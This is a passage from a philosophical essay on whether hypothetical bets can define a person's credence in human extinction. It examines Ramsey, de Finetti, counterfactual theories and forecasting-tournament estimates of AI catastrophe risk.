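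Suppose she takes all this calmly and still gives each world a 0.10 probability of human extinction by 2040. The two worlds have the same past, so if an asteroid is already on course for one Earth, or a laboratory has made a fatal mistake, the same is true in the other. She might therefore think that if humanity dies out in Anna's world, there is a 60% chance that it will die out in hers. The probability that it dies out in Anna's world but not in hers is then 0.04, and the probability that it survives in hers is 0.90. If she can gain or lose only when her own world survives, her fair price per unit of stake is 0.04/0.90, or about 0.04.

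Guaranteeing the duplicate's safety doesn't help. If she knows that humanity will survive in a world with exactly the same past as Anna's, she has evidence that it will survive in Anna's world too. Her credence that it will die out there falls from 0.10 to 0.04/0.90, the same figure as before. In the extreme case, both worlds obey laws that completely determine the future, and they can differ only through the effects of the bet itself. The duplicate would then expect the same fate for both worlds and pay almost nothing. Her price matches Anna's credence only if she thinks the two fates are independent, for example because everything depends on chance events that haven't happened yet. That is a substantial assumption about how extinction would happen, and Anna may not accept it.

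### Choosing among whole courses of the world

In the 1926 essay where he noticed that a bet can change the bettor's opinion, Ramsey also described a theory in which a person chooses among whole courses the world might take, without using money. He imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who convinces the person of this power and then offers a series of options.

Ramsey first builds a scale of value, using a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose Anna prefers one course of the world to another, but doesn't mind whether she gets the better one on heads and the worse one on tails, or the other way round. Ramsey then says that her credence in heads is 1/2. If she values a third course as much as this gamble, its value is halfway between the other two. Repeating the procedure gives values for the other courses.

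He can then define her credence in any proposition. Let β be a course of the world in which the proposition is true, and γ one in which it is false. Suppose Anna is indifferent between having a third course, α, for certain and having β if the proposition is true and γ if it is false. Using the same letters for the values of the three courses, her credence is

> (α − γ)/(β − γ).

For extinction, β might be a history in which humanity dies out painlessly in 2039 after a very happy decade, with a value of 40. In γ, humanity survives for centuries but in great hardship, with a value of 20. If Anna is indifferent between a history worth 22 and an option that gives β if humanity goes extinct and γ if it doesn't, her credence in extinction is (22 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.1.

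This solves several problems. No bookmaker has to find out that humanity has died out, since the experimenter already has unlimited power. Anna doesn't have to be alive to receive anything. There is also no sum of money whose value extinction might change, because each history's value already takes extinction into account. Karni and Schmeidler's comparisons of "a million dollars and my wife has died" with other complete outcomes work in a similar way.

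The history α that Anna can have "for certain" creates a problem because it includes whether humanity dies out. Choosing α saves humanity if humanity survives in that history, and destroys it otherwise. Only the gamble leaves the matter to nature. Anna therefore has to believe that the experimenter can decide whether humanity survives, but won't if she picks the gamble. Her actual credence of 0.10 is about a world in which she thinks nobody has such power. If she came to believe in a being who could prevent extinction at will, she might become more hopeful, or she might become more worried after seeing what it was prepared to offer. The choice would also make her partly responsible for what happened to everyone, which could affect her answer more than her opinion about the risk does.

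Eriksson and Hájek object that a whole world can't be the outcome of a gamble. A complete history must include whether Anna faced the gamble, what she chose and how it turned out. If the history she ranked contains no almighty experimenter, it can't result from an experimenter's offer. If it does contain one, it is very different from any history she expects.

A defender could reply that the outcomes need only describe the parts Anna cares about. That is how people think about most choices, and it would avoid the contradiction. But the less a description covers, the more its value depends on what she expects about the rest. "A very happy decade" may be worth more to her if she imagines centuries of descendants remembering it, and less if she imagines nobody left at the end. Once the same description has different values with and without extinction, the problem of the state-dependent prize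 returns. The defender can add detail to remove the difference, but each addition brings the outcome closer to a complete history, to which Eriksson and Hájek's objection applies.

### Oracles and compulsory bets

A more modest supposition is that an oracle settles the bet, meaning an infallible source that announces whether a proposition is true but has no power to make it true. Suppose the oracle will announce tomorrow whether humans will be extinct by 2040, and Anna's ticket pays 100 straight after the announcement if the answer is yes. Anna and the person who has to pay her will both be alive for the payment, whereas nobody would hear an announcement made in 2040 if humanity had died out by then.

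This removes the reason for a price of 0, but it changes what people know. If the oracle says that humanity will die out, Anna will have at most about thirteen years to use her winnings. She might value extra money more, because she has no reason to save for old age and wants to do many things soon, or less, because shops and farms may stop working once everyone knows. So the relative value of the prize is still unknown, and a price of 5 or 25 could again express a credence of 0.10.

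People who receive a warning may also act on it. Suppose half of Anna's credence of 0.10 concerns disasters that could happen only if nobody saw them coming. Governments would prevent these after a truthful public warning, so an infallible oracle can't announce them as certain. Her credence in extinction in a world with the oracle is therefore 0.05. The oracle could tell only the bookmaker the answer, but Anna would learn it when he paid her, and could tell everyone else.

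We could instead suppose that someone compels Anna to bet, much as de Finetti's individual was "obliged" to name a rate. She then couldn't refuse on the grounds that gambling bores her or that the likely gain isn't worth the trouble. But she refuses an ordinary extinction ticket because it is worthless to her, and compulsion doesn't change that. If she has to name a price before her opponent decides whether she buys or sells, she will still name 0, because at any higher price the opponent would sell her the ticket.

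Adding the oracle to the compulsory bet would give her a reason to name a higher price, because she could then win something. But it wouldn't settle how much a prize is worth to someone who has just learned that humanity will die out.

### The proposals compared

| Supposition | What it repairs | What it distorts or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket pays on a lesser catastrophe or on notice of extinction | A living person can collect | The price concerns a different proposition |
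| Anna survives in a non-human form | She can collect after extinction | She must accept new beliefs about technology or the afterlife |
| An outside bookmaker pays | Someone can establish that she has won | The bookmaker's existence is evidence, and it may intervene |
| A machine pays something that outlasts humanity | Payment needs no survivor and hardly affects her belief | The prize may change in value, and its recipient may die too |
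| A duplicate bets from another world | The bet can't affect Anna's world | The duplicate needs beliefs Anna lacks, and their worlds may share a fate |
| An almighty experimenter offers whole courses of the world | Outcomes include extinction, so no separate prize changes in value | Anna must believe in the experimenter's power, and a whole world may not be a possible outcome of a gamble |
| An oracle settles the bet in advance | Anna can collect and spend the prize | The announcement may change the risk and the value of money |
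| Someone compels Anna to bet | She can't refuse out of reluctance | An uncollectable prize is still worthless |

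## Bets as evidence of credence instead of its definition

Every way of making an extinction ticket pay out either gives Anna new beliefs or leaves the value of the prize unsettled. Someone who accepts this can still think that we can learn something about people's credences from their bets. On the measurement view, a person's betting rate is distinct from their credence but is evidence of it under the right conditions.

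### Betting rates as thermometer readings

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely as not to hold a skater. A bet can express this belief quite precisely because the bettor can adjust how much to risk, whereas a skater can't choose to fall only partway in. But bets are imperfect too, because a person of moderate means who would happily risk $1 at even money on the ice should not risk $1,000, even though the odds are attractive. The usual remedy is to keep the stakes small compared with the bettor's wealth, but large enough to hold the bettor's interest.

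Jeffrey therefore compared betting odds to the height of a column of mercury, which is a reliable sign of temperature within a certain range. Outside that range we look for other signs, such as the reading of an alcohol thermometer in extreme cold or a gas thermometer in extreme heat. Ramsey may have held a similar view. In a passage that Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote, he called betting a "fundamentally sound" way of measuring belief, but said it was not general enough and was bound to be inexact.

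On this view, the puritan who refuses every bet is no longer a counterexample, because he can have credences that his betting doesn't reveal. We can also correct for known distortions. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) describes a method by Jean-Yves Jaffray and Edi Karni for people who already stand to gain or lose money on an event, such as an investor whose shares will fall if a certain candidate wins. The experimenter first works out the size of these hidden gains and losses, then uses bets to find the person's beliefs.

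Such corrections are also easier to justify when we use bets only to measure Anna's credence, because we can decide which bets count using whatever else we know about her, including what she says and whether she takes an umbrella. Someone who defines credence by bets can't rely on a prior understanding of her beliefs to make that decision.

### Whether bets have a reliable range

Rabinowicz and Eriksson object to the thermometer comparison. We can state in degrees the range in which a mercury thermometer is reliable, but there is no range of propositions for which bets are reliable. Some kinds of interference affect only special propositions, such as those about the bettor's future acts, but an offer from someone who seems to know more than the bettor can interfere with a bet on any proposition.

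Schwarz is more optimistic in *Probabilism*. He calls a proposition stable for a person if supposing that she buys or sells particular bets doesn't change how likely she thinks it is. "I will not buy any bets today" is unstable, but he thinks such propositions are a small and special class. That seems right if Anna expects her offers to come from a machine that picks questions at random, but far fewer propositions are stable for her if she expects the offers to come from insiders.

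Rabinowicz and Eriksson are right that bets can mislead about credence in any proposition, but this is less damaging than they suggest. A thermometer can also mislead at any temperature, for instance if the patient has just drunk hot tea, so doctors control how they take the reading. Likewise, the conditions for a reliable bet have to cover who offers it and what the bettor thinks of them, as well as the proposition. These conditions will be hard to describe exactly, but a measuring method can be useful without an exact description of when it fails.

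The measurement view may also preserve the Dutch book argument, which was one reason for wanting a definition. Schwarz imagines a counterpart who has the same beliefs as the person we are assessing, but wants only to get richer and always maximises expected utility. This counterpart bets at her credences on stable propositions. If those credences break the rules of probability, she will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Her desires are odd but consistent, and she chooses correctly given her beliefs, so the fault must lie in the beliefs. Schwarz adds that rules of consistency should be the same for every subject. If so, they apply to Anna's credence in extinction even though she can't make a useful bet on it.

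An ordinary extinction ticket is outside the range in which betting prices are reliable evidence of credence. Anna will pay nothing for it whether her credence is 0.1 or 0.9. We therefore need other evidence of her credence, and also an account of what credence is.

### Credence as a primitive

Eriksson and Hájek propose to treat credence as a primitive concept, one that we don't define in simpler terms. They support this partly with the example of a Zen monk looking at mountains. He believes that Mount Everest is on the other side of the valley and that K2 isn't, but he is indifferent among all things, so he has no preferences about bets. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, no account that ties credences to preferences by definition can be right.

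Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on whether anyone could be as indifferent as the monk, because on most decision theories the preferences of some less extreme people also fit more than one set of beliefs. Anna is an example. If no prize would matter to her after extinction, she is as indifferent to those prizes as the monk is to everything, and her bets can't show whether her credence is 0.1 or 0.9.

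The main objection to primitivism is that it doesn't explain the numbers. Schwarz argues that even if we can't define credence, something must make 0.2 rather than 0.3 the right number for a person's belief in rain. A primitivist can answer with an idea of de Finetti's that doesn't involve behaviour. We take as basic the attitude of being more confident in one proposition than in another, and derive the numbers from it.

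Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn that holds ten balls of different colours. Anna is equally confident in each colour, and exactly as confident in extinction by 2040 as in red. One of the ten colours must be drawn, so if the numbers that measure her confidence obey the rules of probability, each colour gets 0.1, and so does extinction. Her ranking of the propositions wouldn't determine these numbers by itself, because squaring them all would preserve it. But the squared numbers aren't probabilities, because red and blue would get 0.01 each while "red or blue" would get 0.04 instead of 0.02.

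To guarantee a single set of probabilities for all of a person's beliefs, the theory needs six assumptions about her comparisons. One is that for any two propositions, she is either more confident in one or equally confident in both. The most awkward assumption concerns two equally long lists of propositions that contain the same number of truths however things turn out. If she is at least as confident in each proposition on the first list as in its partner on the second, leaving aside the final pair, then she must be at least as confident in the second list's final proposition as in the first's. Few people could check whether their comparisons satisfy this assumption, and anyone who violates it has no numerical credences on this approach. That is a serious drawback in an account of ordinary belief, although Anna's comparison with the urn uses only a small part of the theory.

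Primitivism also leaves open how we find out what someone's credences are. A primitivist can use bets and precautions as evidence, and doesn't have to rely only on the "unsubstantiated verbal reports" by which people reveal a primitive probability, according to the decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes.

### Credence as what tracks truth and guides action

Rabinowicz and Eriksson favour a functional account, which defines beliefs by what they do. On their sketch, beliefs are internal states that come in degrees, and their function is to adjust a person's behaviour to the world so that the person flourishes. This requires beliefs to track the truth and guide action. How well they track the truth might be captured by a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between forecast and truth. Guiding action includes guiding bets, so credence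 and betting are conceptually linked, although interference can make a person's bets differ from their credences.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson admit that the account needs much more work. Confidence can help a learner pass a driving test by calming him, and wishful thinking can improve people's lives without tracking the truth. But the different roles credence plays may point to different numbers. Suppose Anna's evidence supports a credence of 0.10 in extinction, her precautions would make sense if her credence were 0.02, and she feels as calm as someone who is sure of survival. The account doesn't determine her credence without a way to weigh these roles against one another.

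Elliott gives the most weight to preferences. In his example, a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there is one, and we conclude that the child believes in the werewolf. He illustrates the weighting with three roles worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A state needs at least 4 points to count as a given belief, so it must fill the most important role and at least one other. He thinks the connection with preferences also best explains the numbers we use for degrees of belief. If Anna believes a proposition to degree 2/3, a ticket that wins a prize if the proposition is true should be worth, to her, two thirds of the way from nothing to the prize.

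To deal with the monk, Elliott considers what people would prefer if they kept their beliefs but had other desires. He imagines a robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Engineers can work out which preferences each belief setting would produce with every possible desire setting. Two monks with different beliefs have the same preferences now, but their preferences would differ if they started to want things. Similarly, we could distinguish a credence of 0.1 in extinction from one of 0.9 by supposing that Anna cared about bacteria deep in the Earth's crust.

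This is also a hypothetical, so it raises some of the same questions. A person who cared mainly about bacteria might also come to think differently about extinction. Elliott can reply that we hold fixed an internal state, identified by its effects in typical, well-functioning people rather than by Anna's answer to one offer. He also interprets all of a person's beliefs together, so Anna's opinions about Ben and the coffee needn't compete with her confidence that she will sleep. But people may not store beliefs and desires separately, and Elliott grants that no human is likely to fit any decision theory exactly. He expects to find only states that fit closely enough, and the fit may be too loose to distinguish a credence of 0.10 from one of 0.12.

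### Choosing which hazard to remove

If bets are only evidence of credence, we can look for better evidence where they fail. For extinction, we could use a choice in which survival is at stake, so that nobody has to pay a prize afterwards. In an invented case, Anna thinks two things could wipe out humanity by 2040. One is AI, and her credence that it will do so if nobody intervenes is p. The other is a comet, which astronomers agree has a chance q of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A helper can completely remove one hazard and asks Anna to choose which.

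If the helper removes the AI hazard, humanity survives unless the comet hits, so the chance of survival is 1 − q. If the helper removes the comet, the chance of survival is 1 − p. Anna should therefore remove the AI hazard if p is above q, and the comet if p is below q. If she is indifferent,

> 1 − q = 1 − p, so that p = q.

We could in principle find her credence by varying q. If she would remove the AI hazard when the comet's chance is 0.09, but remove the comet when its chance is 0.11, her credence is about 0.10.

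Nobody has to outlive humanity, and Anna doesn't need to value anything that exists after extinction. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because there are only two outcomes and she wants the better one to be as likely as possible. Other dangers make no difference if they are unrelated to these two, because if humanity has a chance s of surviving them, its overall chance of survival is multiplied by s under both of Anna's options.

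The case resembles those Jacques Drèze studied, in which people can influence an event. Baccelli quotes Drèze's paradoxical-sounding claim that we can define a subjective probability precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it. Anna chooses the probability of an AI catastrophe, since she can reduce it to 0, but her choice reveals p, the risk she thinks she would run by leaving AI alone. Even if Spohn is right that she has no overall credence in extinction while she decides, she can still compare the risks under her two options.

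The calculation assumes that removing one hazard doesn't change the other. Suppose the helper would make AI safe, and safe AI would deflect half of all dangerous comets. Removing the AI hazard would then leave a risk of q/2, so Anna, with a credence of 0.10, would be indifferent when q is 0.20.

It also assumes that the two disasters are equally bad and that survival is equally good either way. If Anna thinks extinction by AI would be twice as bad, perhaps because it would come sooner or because people would be to blame, a credence of 0.10 again looks like 0.20. Small differences in the value of survival matter too. If surviving with safe AI would be 5% better than surviving with AI as it is, counting extinction as 0, she is indifferent when 1.05(1 − q) = 0.90, so q is about 0.14.

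The problem of state-dependent value therefore remains. Someone with a credence of 0.10 who thinks extinction by AI is twice as bad as the comet will make the same choices as someone with a credence of 0.20 who thinks the two disasters are equally bad. We can make the assumption that they are equally bad easier to defend by replacing the comet with a machine that would do exactly what Anna fears from AI, at the same time, if a random device started it. Tsakas recommends a similar strategy for his own method, which he compares to instrumental variables in econometrics. Both methods need assumptions, but the investigator can choose a setting in which they are plausible.

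Finally, the offer must leave Anna's belief unchanged. An offer to remove the AI hazard implies that the problem is solvable, so she may conclude that others would have solved it anyway. If this lowers her credence from 0.10 to 0.06, she will be indifferent at q = 0.06, and her choices won't reveal what she believed before the offer.

A more realistic helper would be a foundation that can pay for one of two safety projects, neither of which is certain to work. That is less surprising than a complete cure, but Anna's choice then also depends on how likely she thinks each project is to work. Suppose she thinks the AI project has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and the comet project a 40% chance. If the hazards are statistically independent, she is indifferent when the chance of a comet catastrophe without the comet project is about 0.05, because humanity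 then has about an 87% chance of surviving both hazards whichever project gets the money. Her credence in an AI catastrophe without the AI project is still 0.10.

The choice between hazards can't define credence either. The Zen monk would be indifferent at every value of q, and someone who welcomed extinction would remove the less likely hazard. This method also works only for bad events that someone could prevent. Tsakas notes that methods that rely on influence don't apply to settled facts, such as whether it rained in Peru last night. An ordinary bet is usually better for those.

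### Comparing extinction with a draw from an urn

Decision theorists often compare an event with a draw from an urn by attaching the same prize to each. Suppose Anna can choose one of two tickets. The first pays 100 in 2040 if humanity is extinct, and the second pays 100 in 2040 if someone has drawn a red ball from an urn in which a proportion q of the balls are red. If the prize is equally valuable in every case, she is indifferent when p = q, just as she is with the two hazards.

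But the extinction ticket still needs a payer. Without one it is worthless, and Anna will prefer the urn ticket even if only one ball in a million is red. If we suppose that someone would pay, the value of money after extinction matters again. Let k be its value relative to money after survival. The extinction ticket is worth pk per unit of prize. The urn ticket is worth q(1 − p) + qpk, because red may come up whether or not humanity survives. She is indifferent when

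> q = pk/(pk + 1 − p).

This is the same formula as for her fair price. When k is 1, using an urn instead of a price removes the effect of her attitude to risk, since both tickets offer the same prize. But it doesn't provide a payer or determine the value of k.

Someone could also ask Anna whether she is more confident in extinction or in a red ball. That requires no prize or payer, but it relies on her knowing which she is more confident in and answering honestly.

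## Whether hypothetical bets give AI catastrophe credences a definite value

Anna can say whether she is more confident in extinction than that a red ball will be drawn, but people who publish figures for AI catastrophe rarely say what they are comparing it to or what they would bet. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed that it could. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

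If this figure is a betting rate, Hubinger would rather buy than sell a ticket, priced at 10, that pays 100 if AI has killed all humans by September 2036. That preference only sets a lower bound on the credence, so 0.11 and 0.9 both fit. Since nobody could collect on a winning ticket, the bet would have to be prepaid or hypothetical.

A prepaid bet would reveal very little about a person's credence in extinction. If the bet is a ten-year loan that extinction would cancel, a credence of 0.10 makes about as much difference as an extra percentage point on the borrower's discount rate, so we couldn't tell whether the borrower was mildly worried about extinction or just slightly impatient. That leaves hypothetical bets, and for these we need to know what event the bet is on, its terms, and what the person would do in the imagined circumstances.

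### Specifying the event

Hubinger's wording is clearer than most, because he wrote about all humans and specified a time period. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the words Axios quotes. Adding a condition can change the credence. Suppose Anna thinks there is an even chance that safeguards will be adequate, and that AI can cause extinction only if they aren't. If her credence in extinction given inadequate safeguards is 0.10, her overall credence is 0.05.

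Other public estimates concern different events. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Many people in the field call their estimate their P(doom), but some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Kestin and Soares's survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development". An MIT study counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

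Forecasting studies show how much the definition can change the answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. According to Hadshar's summary of its results on AI, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humans within five years as a catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the Institute's 2026 survey, which used a similar definition of catastrophe but asked about two scenarios for AI progress.

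| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Condition | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left (2022) | None | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years (2022) | None | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years (2026) | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years (2026) | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |

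The two panels are different, so the table can't show how opinion changed between 2022 and 2026. Within each panel, though, changing the event or the condition multiplies the figure by four or five.

We can mostly remove this kind of indeterminacy by writing a better question. The problem also has little to do with betting. If Anna hasn't decided whether "doom" includes a world where people survive but AI is in charge, she has no single proposition in mind, and a primitivist would have as much trouble assigning her a credence as de Finetti would. Even a better question will leave some vagueness. Some of the experts in the 2026 survey thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If terrorists use an AI system to help design a virus that kills people, it isn't obvious whether AI caused the deaths.

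### Stalnaker and Lewis on what would have happened

Suppose Anna has a precise event in mind, human extinction by 2036. The hypothetical-bet analysis then defines her credence by what she would pay for a bet on that event if someone could settle the bet, and there may be no fact about how much she would pay.

W. V. Quine gave an example with two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been Italian, or both French? Neither answer seems true. Yet one of them has to be true according to a principle called conditional excluded middle:

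> Either C would be the case if A were the case, or C would not be the case if A were the case.

Lewis rejected the principle. In some of the closest worlds where the composers are compatriots, both are Italian, and in others both are French. On his account an answer is true only if it holds in all of these worlds, so both answers are false. Stalnaker accepted the principle, because on his account there is always a single closest world. He said that in the composers' case our idea of similarity doesn't determine which world that is. However we make the idea precise, one of the two answers is true, so "one or the other" is true. But neither answer is true on every way of making it precise, so it is indeterminate which is right.

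The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives arguments for both sides. In favour of Stalnaker, most people think it 50% likely that a fair coin that is never flipped would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. These claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%, as Stalnaker's principle requires. In favour of Lewis, it seems right that if the composers had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, and also that Verdi might have been French. If "might" means "it is not the case that he wouldn't", both original answers are false. Stalnaker replied that "might" usually expresses what the speaker can't rule out.

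Now suppose the circumstances K include only that some party able to outlive humanity offers Anna a ticket that pays 100. In some of the closest worlds, the offer makes her more worried and her fair price is 18, while in others it reassures her and her fair price is 5. On Lewis's account, it is false that her fair price would be 18 and false that it would be 5. No number satisfies the analysis, so it gives her no credence in extinction. On Stalnaker's account, the analysis gives her one, but it is indeterminate whether it is 0.18 or 0.05.

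A few philosophers deny that there is any indeterminacy. John Hawthorne prefers the view that for every possibility there is a unique closest world. On this view, Anna's credence would be definite, but no one could discover which of the two figures it was. Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, finds such views incredible. He retells a joke about a boy who runs out of things to say on a date and asks the girl whether, if she had a sister, the sister would like potato pancakes. The joke is funny because there is plainly no fact about what a merely possible sister would like.

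Rieger argues that counterfactuals can't describe facts that are independent of our interests, because, as with Caesar in Korea, we have to choose which facts to hold fixed. Lewis himself said that the closeness of worlds depends on the "relative importances we attach" to different respects of similarity, and that these can vary between people and occasions. This might not matter much if speakers nearly always agreed, but Rieger points out that they disagree even about simple cases. In one, due to Sidney Morgenbesser, you refuse to bet on heads, and the coin, which falls purely by chance, lands heads. If we hold the result fixed, on the grounds that your bet couldn't have affected it, you would have won. But if we hold fixed only the history up to your choice and imagine the toss afresh, we can't say that you would have won. Rieger thinks nothing could settle which method is right.

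The same two methods give different prices for Anna. If we hold her present confidence fixed, because she formed it before anyone mentioned a bet, her price is 10. If we imagine how she would react once a payer appeared, it may be 5 or 18. Anna's credence depends on her own mind, but it shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is describing her. If two biographers regard different worlds as closest, and one gives her a credence of 0.05 and the other 0.18, they shouldn't both be right.

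Lewis and Stalnaker thought many counterfactuals are determinate enough to be useful, and Rieger doesn't claim to have proved them wrong. If a machine that picks its questions at random offered Anna a bet on tomorrow's rain, her price would be much the same in all the closest worlds. Extinction is harder because we can infer almost nothing from what we know about the actual world about what a payer who outlives humanity would be like. Stalnaker also pointed out that a sentence with no fixed truth value of its own can still express a definite proposition in a particular context. A defender of the betting definition can therefore keep adding details to K until Anna would have the same price in every closest world.

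### One credence, many prices

Once a defender adds those details, the price depends on which details they choose. Let p be Anna's credence in extinction before any offer, and c her fair price per unit of stake. Suppose the bet can't affect whether humanity dies out, and the parties settle both price and prize afterwards. The effects of the payer, the offer and the prize then combine in one formula:

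> c/(1 − c) = p/(1 − p) × a × b × k.

Here a is how many times as likely it is that such a payer exists if extinction is coming as it is if humanity will survive. Similarly, b is how many times as likely the payer is to make the offer, given that it exists. As before, k is the relative value of money after extinction. With a credence of 0.10, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, and Anna's price for a ticket that pays 100 varies as follows:

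| Payer (a) | Offer (b) | Prize (k) | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | about 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |

Specifying the bet in other ways would widen the range of prices. An ordinary ticket that nobody can cash has a price of 0, and if Anna learns something different from an offer to buy than from an offer to sell, she may have no fair price. The two prices of 10 also have different explanations. In one case nothing distorts the price, while in the other her reassurance at the payer's existence exactly offsets her alarm at its interest in the Earth.

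Anna's belief before the offer is the same in every row. She has the same evidence about AI and the same reasons for taking precautions, and she is as confident of extinction as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten balls. We can describe this belief without choosing a payer or a prize, which is good evidence that no particular bet constitutes it.

The formula also implies that we could use a badly specified bet to track changes in her credence. Suppose new evidence doubles her odds, p/(1 − p), from 1/9 to 2/9, which raises her credence to about 0.18, and doesn't affect a, b or k. Her price then rises from about 3 to about 5 in the first row, and from 40 to about 57 in the last. An investigator who knew nothing about a, b and k except that they were constant could tell that she had become more worried and by what factor her odds had changed, but not how worried she was to begin with.

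### Choosing one bet or accepting a range

A defender could stipulate a particular bet, such as one made with the machine and paid in water for elephants. This would give definite numbers, at least for people who care about elephants. But, as with the convention that k is 1, the number may not be the person's credence, because it also depends on how much they think the elephants would need the water. If the defender instead stipulates that a, b and k are all 1, the number is Anna's credence, but the definition is circular again.

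On a more modest view, a credence is the whole range of prices across the admissible specifications. Lewis took a similar view of counterfactuals, accepting those that are true on every permissible way of measuring similarity. If the rows of the table were the admissible specifications, it would be true that Anna's credence is between 0.02 and 0.5, and indeterminate whether it is 0.10. This view may seem to fit the rough way most people think about extinction.

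But we have to decide which specifications are admissible. If all of them are, the range includes 0, because of the ordinary ticket, and extends almost to 1, because k could be enormous. We need some idea of what Anna believes before we can exclude a specification for distorting her belief.

The range can also be wide when the belief is definite. Imagine that in 2036 a machine will draw a ball from an urn of ten and kill everyone if it is red. Anna knows that exactly one ball is red and that nothing else threatens humanity, so her credence in extinction is exactly 10%. Yet if k can be anything from 0.5 to 3, the prize alone can make her price anything from about 5 to 25.

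A better reason to describe some credences as ranges is that people don't always have a settled view about which of two events is more likely. Anna might be more confident in extinction than in drawing the only red ball from an urn of fifty, and less confident than in drawing it from an urn of four, but have no settled view about any urn in between. Every number between 0.02 and 0.25 then fits her opinion equally well. This range comes from what she believes and doesn't depend on anyone imagining a bet. The range also affects what she should do. If a precaution is worth taking at any credence above 0.01, she should take it. If another is worth taking only above 0.15, her opinion about extinction doesn't settle whether she should take it.

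Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean that every number that fits his opinion is above 0.10. He could equally have had a definite figure in mind and chosen not to state it.

### How forecasting studies score answers about extinction

Studies that ask about extinction need a way to reward careful answers without waiting for the event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a domain with "slow accuracy feedback", and forecasts of extinction itself may never get any. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Hadshar explains that forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored well if those predictions were accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money rewarded things other than predicting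 extinction, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller disasters.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem of payment, because the organisers can pay everyone while they are alive. But it rewards accurate beliefs about other people's answers rather than about extinction. Suppose Anna's credence in extinction is 0.10 and she expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.004. She earns most by predicting 0.004, and her reward doesn't depend on what she gives as her own probability. If the organisers asked for only one number and scored it by its distance from other people's answers, she would do best to say 0.004. The method may well encourage people to think hard, since good arguments are likely to influence other careful forecasters too. But it doesn't turn an answer about extinction into a bet on extinction, so we still rely on forecasters to report their own opinions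 honestly.

Even professional forecasters can confuse the two kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the expert panel behind the 2026 survey. A comment on it thanks the Institute for revising its report after an error over a question that involved predicting other people's judgments.

Forecasters who scored well at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the tournament's AI experts, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but it was 0.24% among the five who scored in the top fifth at predicting others. This is weak evidence that the lower figure is more accurate. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters but no better at predicting experts, and Hadshar suggests that they may have just known one another's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential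 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whom to trust either. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with forecasts of extinction. Superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, had also underestimated its progress more than experts had. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

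The tournament's organisers also asked a sample of college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 2% when they asked for percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, they first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. The examples probably pulled the answers down, but a person with a settled opinion shouldn't be so easy to influence. Many of the graduates may have had no particular credence until they were asked, like Anna with the Peruvian road. We shouldn't infer the same about specialists who have considered the subject for years, but nobody seems to have asked them the second version of the question.

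The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to connect beliefs about extinction with events that people will live to see. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

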